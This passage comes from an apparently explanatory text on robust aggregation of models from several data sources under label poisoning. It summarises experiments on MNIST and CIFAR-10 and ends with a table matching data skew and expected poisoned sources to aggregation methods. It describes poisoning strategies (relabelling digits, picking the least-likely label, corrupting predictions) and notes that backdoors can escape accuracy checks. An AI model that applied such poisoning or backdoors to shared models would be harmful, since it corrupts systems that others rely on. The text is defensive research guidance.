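Peng and colleagues tested this with ten sources, one of which either relabelled digit b as 9 − b or chose the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. When each source held one class, the plain mean was the most accurate rule on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the sources had similar data, the mean was clearly worse than the robust rules for a simple model on MNIST. At a moderate skew of α = 1, some robust rules did as well as the mean or better. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on training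 without a central server, found that the mean can also outperform the robust rules when the honest sources are poorly connected to each other.

This result doesn't transfer directly to votes. It assumes that poisoned sources train as agreed, but a retailer that submits its own model can return any prediction. The theorem also measures how well training of a shared model succeeds overall, so a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact could go unnoticed. And later rounds of training can correct a small error in a shared model, while a vote happens once and a small change can put a different class on top. When Dhasade and colleagues corrupted predictions instead of labels, the plain mean did slightly worse than the best robust rule even at α = 0.3.

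### Choosing a method

The table starts from the number of sources whose data include each class, because the same α can mean different things. "Trusted data" means labelled examples that no source could have tampered with.

| Skew | Poisoned sources expected | Trusted data | Method to try first | Guarantee that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sources know every class | None | Not needed | Average the probabilities | A certificate, often for fewer sources than with a vote |
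| Most sources know every class | No more than the vote gaps cover | Not needed | Majority vote, with no answer on small gaps if mistakes are costly | Vote-gap certificate |
| Few sources know some classes | None | Not needed | FENS | None |
| Few sources know some classes | One or two | None | A vote in which uninformed models abstain, with people checking the weakest classes | Vote-gap certificate where the gap is wide enough |
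| Few sources know some classes | Several, but fewer than half | Thousands of examples | A model trained on the trusted data alone, compared with DeepSet-TM and the vote | Poisoned sources can't affect the trusted model; DeepSet-TM has mainly test results |
| One or two classes per source | None | Not needed | Pool the data, or use FENS if the data must stay private | None |
| One or two classes per source | A few, with false labels only | None | Federated training with a plain mean | A limit on the training error, but no protection against backdoors |
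| One or two classes per source | Any number, with full control of their models | Enough to train a classifier | A model trained on the trusted data alone | Poisoned sources have no influence |
| One or two classes per source | One or more, with full control of their models | None | No automatic predictions until more sources know each class | None |
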